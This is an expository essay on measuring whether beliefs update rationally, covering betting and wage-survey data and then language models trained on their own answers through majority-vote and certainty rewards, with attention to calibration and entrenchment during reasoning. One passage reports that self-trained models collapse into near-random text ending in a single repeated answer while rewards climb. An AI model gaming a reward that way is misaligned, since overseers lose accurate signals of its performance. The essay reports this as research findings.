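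On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for about 286,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, if we treat the prices as credences. With very small trades excluded, the excess was only 1.2%. But an average near zero can hide errors in opposite directions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied sports bets and options on the American S&P 500 share index, and found too much movement long before the result and generally too little near the end. They attribute this to the strength of the news, since today's events are usually weak evidence about share prices in three months but strong evidence about prices tomorrow. People who know which way to revise a belief, but not how far, may revise it by a middling amount, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news.

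An experiment supports this explanation. Participants saw a card from one of two decks and judged which deck it came from. They treated weak evidence as up to twice as informative as it was, and changed their beliefs too little when the card was strong evidence. To test for the same pattern in markets, Augenblick and colleagues plotted belief movement against uncertainty reduction at different times before the result. For Bayesians, the points should lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. The fitted line started above zero and had a slope below 1.

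### Wage expectations

The largest excess by far comes from a survey of American workers. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used a survey in which 2,456 people estimated how likely their best job offer in the next four months was to fall into each of six wage ranges. They answered again four months later, and some answered a third time. Summed over the six ranges, movement averaged 0.936 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.181, so beliefs moved 518% as much as uncertainty fell. The ratio was almost the same for people who had received a job offer in the meantime as for those who had not.

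Much of the movement came from people assigning substantial probabilities to wage ranges they had first given a probability of zero. This happened in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, depending on the cut-off. They might have been overreacting to news, but we would also expect this if their first answers were overprecise. If someone is very certain of one narrow range and, four months later, equally certain of a different one, their beliefs have moved a lot but their uncertainty has not fallen.

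The survey is less suitable for the test than the forecasts were. Each round asked about a different four-month period, so Brown and Chan had to assume that the wages available to each person had stayed the same. The wage ranges also changed between rounds, so Brown and Chan had to fit a curve to the later answers to make the rounds comparable. They found no sign that wage offers in general had shifted, but could not check this for each person.

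### Regressing changes of belief on earlier beliefs

Another test checks whether an agent's credence predicts its own next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised it for language models, but it works for any agent. The analyst fits a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in credence = intercept + slope × earlier credence

The usual least-squares method gives

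slope = sum of (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / sum of (*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²

where *b*ᵢ is the earlier credence in case *i*, *d*ᵢ is the change that followed, and *b̄* and *d̄* are their averages. For a Bayesian, no credence should predict a rise or a fall, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that credences tend to move back towards the middle. An agent that goes from 0.6 to 0.69 and from 0.4 to 0.31, for example, has a slope of 0.9.

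The slope alone would miss an agent that added 0.1 to every credence, since it would be zero. The intercept would be 0.1, and it too should be zero for a Bayesian. The slope also can't be calculated if every case starts at the same credence, as with the agent that always starts at 0.55. Including both answers to each question solves this, because one credence then goes from 0.55 to 1 and the other from 0.45 to 0, which gives a slope of 9. When the data include every claim together with its negation, the two tests measure the same thing on different scales:

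average shortfall of movement = 2 × slope × variance of the earlier credences

Here the variance is 0.0025, so the formula gives 2 × 9 × 0.0025 = 0.045, which is the difference between 0.2475 and 0.2025.

### What both tests assume

The martingale property concerns the agent's own expectations, but both tests use what actually happened across many cases. Expectations and outcomes agree only if the agent's initial credences were right on average. In an example from Brown and Chan, a Bayesian starts with a credence of 0.7 in claims of which only half are true, then learns the truth about each. Average movement is 0.29 and average uncertainty reduction is 0.21, so the Bayesian fails the test despite updating perfectly. Smaller errors in the initial credences affect the result less. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 Bayesians who started at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, their test rejected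 them 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance.

Errors in reporting credences also bias the results. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that random errors make a rational agent appear to overreact on both tests. If someone whose credence is steady at 0.6 happens to report 0.7, the next report will probably be lower, and this looks like a change of mind. For errors with variance σ², the average excess of movement grows by 2σ² per change, and a Bayesian's slope becomes

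slope = −σ² / (variance of true credences + σ²)

Random errors in reported credences can hide confidence gained without evidence. The shortfall of 0.045 in the jump from 0.55 to 1 would disappear if reports of the initial credence had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. An entrenched agent with a true slope of 0.25 would appear to have a slope of zero if true credences had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1.

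An excess can be too large to explain this way. The forecasters' 20% excess would require errors with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for credences near 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. In the wage survey, people would have had to misstate their first answers across the six ranges by a total of 116 percentage points out of a possible 200.

With at least three reports from each agent, Akke and colleagues can correct for noise. For the regression, they use the report before the earlier credence to separate that credence's true part from its error, because errors in different reports should be unrelated. For the movement test, they estimate the noise from how often one change reverses the previous one, and subtract it. In a simulation of a rational agent with noisy reports, these corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to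 −0.001. But the movement correction may also remove real faults, since an agent that truly overreacts and then changes its mind produces the same reversals. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random swings in what a person really believes should count as a departure from Bayesian updating, not as noise to remove.

Even with perfect reports, a failed test shows only that an agent's credences at two times do not fit together. Suppose an agent raises its credence from 0.55 to 0.7 in every case. Its movement is 0.0225 and its uncertainty reduction is 0.0375, whether its evidence justified 0.55 all along or 0.55 was too cautious and 0.7 is correct. Similarly, if all 100 volcanologists go from 0.6 to 0.9, their credences were wrong on average in the autumn, in the spring or both times. Finding out which requires examining what they did over the winter or waiting to see what the volcanoes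 do.

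## Language models that learn or reason from their own outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. It can learn or reason from its own output, and both processes resemble the volcanologist's winter. In training, the model produces answers, and its developers adjust its parameters to make some of those answers more likely, which affects every later answer. In reasoning, the model writes out a chain of thought before answering, and each step depends on what it has already written. The parameters stay the same, so reasoning changes only the belief that the model expresses in that answer.

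Researchers can measure a model's credence by asking it for a percentage, calculating the probability it assigns to an answer, or counting how often it gives that answer when asked repeatedly. These measures can disagree.

### Rewards without correct answers

In reinforcement learning, developers sample several of a model's answers to a question, give each a reward, and adjust the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known answer with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

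He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect on a single question. Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the previous version of the model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives

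new odds on the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

The formula has the same form as Bayes's theorem, with e^(1/β) in place of the strength of the evidence. If β is 1, an answer that the model gives 55% of the time rises to 77% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three, whether or not it is correct. Real training raises the probability by less than this in each round, but He, Zuo and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and each round makes that answer more likely.

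Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward certainty directly. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for one token is

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The reward is minus the average entropy over the whole response, so the model earns more by being surer of each token. This method needs no vote, so it also works for questions whose answers are too long to match against one another.

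### Why accuracy can rise

Both rewards made models more accurate. The table shows results on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school competition), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The models trained on these test questions without the answers.

| Model | Reward | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
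| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Certainty | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Certainty | MATH-500 | 76.2% | 82.3% |

Some of the gain has little to do with certainty. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards and, in a separate run, with a reward for putting the answer in the required format. Each of these rewards raised the model's average accuracy on five tests from about 50% to 53%, while the certainty reward raised it to 58%.

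A model can also become more accurate by always giving its most common answer. Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, giving one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, and its more common answer is right for 70% of the questions. A single response is then right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If training makes the model always give its more common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. Training has made better use of knowledge the model already had. But if we treat how often the model gives an answer as its credence in that answer, its credence in the more common answer has risen from 0.7 to 1, while that answer is still right only 70% of the time. The model is now overconfident, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.30.

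This cannot be the whole explanation, because after training, a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose that the right answer is 7, and that among ten responses, two say 12, one says 7 and the rest all differ. The label is then 12, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly earn nothing. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. But only 12 earns a reward in this example, so training on that question alone would still favour a wrong answer.

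Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how the model can improve anyway. Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Correct answers tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while each wrong answer tends to push them in a different direction, so wrong labels largely cancel out. On five models, the average adjustment from majority votes had almost exactly the same direction as the average from correct answers.

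To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards. The direction of the average adjustment did not change when they picked the rewards at random. When they instead picked those for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, agreement with the right direction fell from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means no agreement. They therefore expect majority voting to fail when the same errors recur across questions, as with widespread misconceptions.

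They also tested a model on hard problems that were not in its training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples from the unchanged model would get right by chance. A model's answers to other questions can contain information about the one at hand, like the 990 tosses of other coins from the same mint. This can justify some extra confidence, but only as much as the gain in accuracy supports.

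### When the majority is wrong

Taking more samples does not correct a wrong majority. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority of 15 responses is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from chance variation, which more samples remove. Their proposed method trains more cautiously when the vote is close, but it cannot detect when a decisive majority is wrong. In general, detecting this requires outside information. If the volcanologist could poll 64 copies of herself, their agreement would show what she tends to conclude, but all 64 might share the same mistake.

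He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for certainty. On 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it had first favoured, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training on problems where it favoured wrong answers still helped it solve two other problems, which fits the finding that adjustments carry over between questions.

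Accuracy can collapse if training continues. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that majority-vote training initially worked about as well as training on correct answers. On a large set of difficult problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the rewards jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. The reward measures only whether the model's responses agree, and they now agreed almost perfectly.

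He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. One certainty reward, which multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, favoured very short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Two others, based on average entropy, led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the labels became less accurate before performance fell sharply, and removing the wrong ones from training kept the model stable. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong consensus can reinforce itself. Once the model stops producing the correct answer to a question, voting cannot recover it.

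Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in several ways. Stopping at the right moment worked well, and they needed correct answers for only 1% of the problems to find that moment. Taking all the labels from the original model also kept training stable, perhaps because the model's growing agreement with itself could no longer change the labels. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. When the model trained on a very small set, the 30 AIME problems, it settled on one answer to almost every problem and its accuracy stayed high.

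### Effects on calibration

Most of these studies measured accuracy rather than calibration. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained with four rewards of this kind, including majority voting and certainty. The models were somewhat more accurate than before this training, but their calibration was still relatively poor. This does not show that the training made their calibration worse.

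Whether a model becomes more confident by training on its own answers depends largely on how developers select those answers. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time and trains on a random sample of its own answers, about 70% of the sample will be that answer, so on average the answer's probability stays the same. Majority voting instead makes that answer the only label, much like hard assignment.

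*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) suggests that repeated self-training need not distort confidence much. A model's temperature is a setting that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. After five rounds of standard self-training, a small model had a calibration error of 0.090 at a temperature chosen before the first round. Choosing a new temperature using correct answers reduced the error only to 0.089. The old temperature worked badly in some other versions of the training. When half the training data came from a reference set instead of the model, the old temperature left an error of 0.192, but a new one chosen without correct answers reduced it to 0.074. Changing the temperature can correct general overconfidence, but a model that favours a wrong answer will still favour it afterwards.

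Training on correct answers can cause overconfidence too. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made Qwen3-8B more accurate, but also raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this training increased the probability of both correct and incorrect responses. A reward that depends only on whether an answer is correct encourages overconfidence. The model with a 70% favourite receives an average reward of 0.58 if it varies its answers and 0.70 if it always gives the favourite, with no penalty for appearing certain.

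### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One remedy is to include the model's stated confidence in the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence *c*. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward combines correctness with a Brier score:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

If an answer has probability *q* of being correct and the model states confidence *c*, the average reward is *q*² − (*c* − *q*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

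The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* covers any proper score with limited penalties. Under a score with unlimited penalties, such as the logarithmic score, a model could get a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. That answer would receive a reward of 0, while an answer with a 10% chance of being correct, given with 10% confidence, would receive −0.23 on average.

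Across a range of datasets, the combined reward substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But the combined reward requires correct answers to the training questions, and self-training is meant to work without them.

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) improved calibration without using any correct answers. They asked a model whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True". This probability was better calibrated than the confidence the model normally stated, so they trained the model to match it. Calibration error fell by 56% to 78% across four small models. A model can therefore correct some of its overconfidence by itself if it already contains a better-calibrated signal.

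### Reasoning and entrenchment

In *Martingale Score*, He and colleagues (a different team from He, Zuo and colleagues) introduced the regression test for predictable changes of belief and applied it to models that reason. They tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, considered opinions from an online debating forum, and decided whether a conference should accept papers. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to stick to its initial view.

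The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions for chain-of-thought reasoning, which indicates entrenchment. The three exceptions all came from paper review when the models were told to stick to their initial view, where one would least expect them. Instructions to think critically made little difference on average.

The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the forum opinions. These slopes are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning, so their effects can add up. If a slope of 0.103 stayed the same for ten steps, two credences that began 0.1 apart would end about 0.27 apart. But in debates between two copies of a model, none of the 18 slopes for forecasting differed significantly from zero.

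In forecasting, combinations with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. A slope of zero went with a score just under that, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score above it. This is evidence against the most favourable explanation, that the models started out too cautious and reasoning corrected this. If that were so, larger slopes should have gone with better scores. But the finding is a correlation across combinations, and He and colleagues did not find it in paper review.

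The study also depends on GPT-4o's judgment of the credence expressed at each stage of the reasoning. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated a small sample. Random errors by the judge cannot explain the positive slopes, because they push the slope below zero, but a systematic error could. If a model opens with cautious wording and ends with a firm conclusion, the judge may record a rise in confidence that is partly a change of style.

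All six models were more than eighteen months old by December 2026. He and colleagues also did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek R1 is such a model. The results are therefore good evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning can entrench beliefs, but weak evidence about how often it does so in current models.

### Beliefs that drift and then settle

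In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few separately sampled answers ("seeds") in the prompt reduced the early drift, as did training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

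A belief can become stable without evidence to support it. Suppose an urn contains one black and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of black balls is a martingale and eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that counted its own random answers as evidence would settle on a belief in the same way, without learning anything.

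Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilizes beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness". The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of common-sense questions. The Brier score here sums the errors for all options, so it can exceed 1.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
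| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Five seeds after training | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

Without seeds, the model's beliefs settled, but they were far less accurate than its direct answers. Five seeds restored the accuracy but left calibration worse than with a direct answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions, however, five seeds reduced the calibration error from 0.246 to 0.128. Combining five seeds with training for stability improved calibration on all three question sets in the study, so stability can be useful. But results were mixed without this training, which shows that stability can't replace checking a model's answers.

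### Whether reasoning improves calibration

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves calibration. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning reduced a model's calibration error from 42% to 34% on factual questions and from 32% to 22% on school mathematics problems. But *Martingale Score* suggests that reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already lean, and links this to worse forecasts.

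Both results can be true. Reasoning can reduce calibration error by making answers more accurate. If a model always states 90% confidence and reasoning raises its accuracy from 48% to 56%, its calibration error falls from 42 to 34 percentage points, even though its confidence has not changed. Reasoning is more likely to have this effect on mathematics problems, which a model can solve by working through them, than on forecasts, where thinking longer adds no new information about the event. Neither study settles whether a long chain of thought is better calibrated than a short one.

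In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, training improved calibration more than reasoning alone did. A reward based on how much the model's sampled answers varied reduced the calibration error to 7% on factual questions and 3% on mathematics problems. A reward based on the Brier score left an error of 33% on the mathematics problems, about the same as before training. Calibration learned on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another.

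### Wrong answers and stated confidence

A simpler check is to ask a model factual questions and let it decline to answer. The tester then takes the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

This rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know a fact, but it does not measure stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model might have a credence of 0.6 in its best answer to each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, about 60 answers will be right and 40 wrong, so its rate is 100%. If it declines whenever its credence is below 0.7, it answers none of them and its rate is 0%, though only its policy on when to answer has changed. A model that claimed to be certain of all 100 answers and got 60 right would also have a rate of 100%. A tester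 would have to ask for a probability with each answer to tell it apart from the calibrated model.
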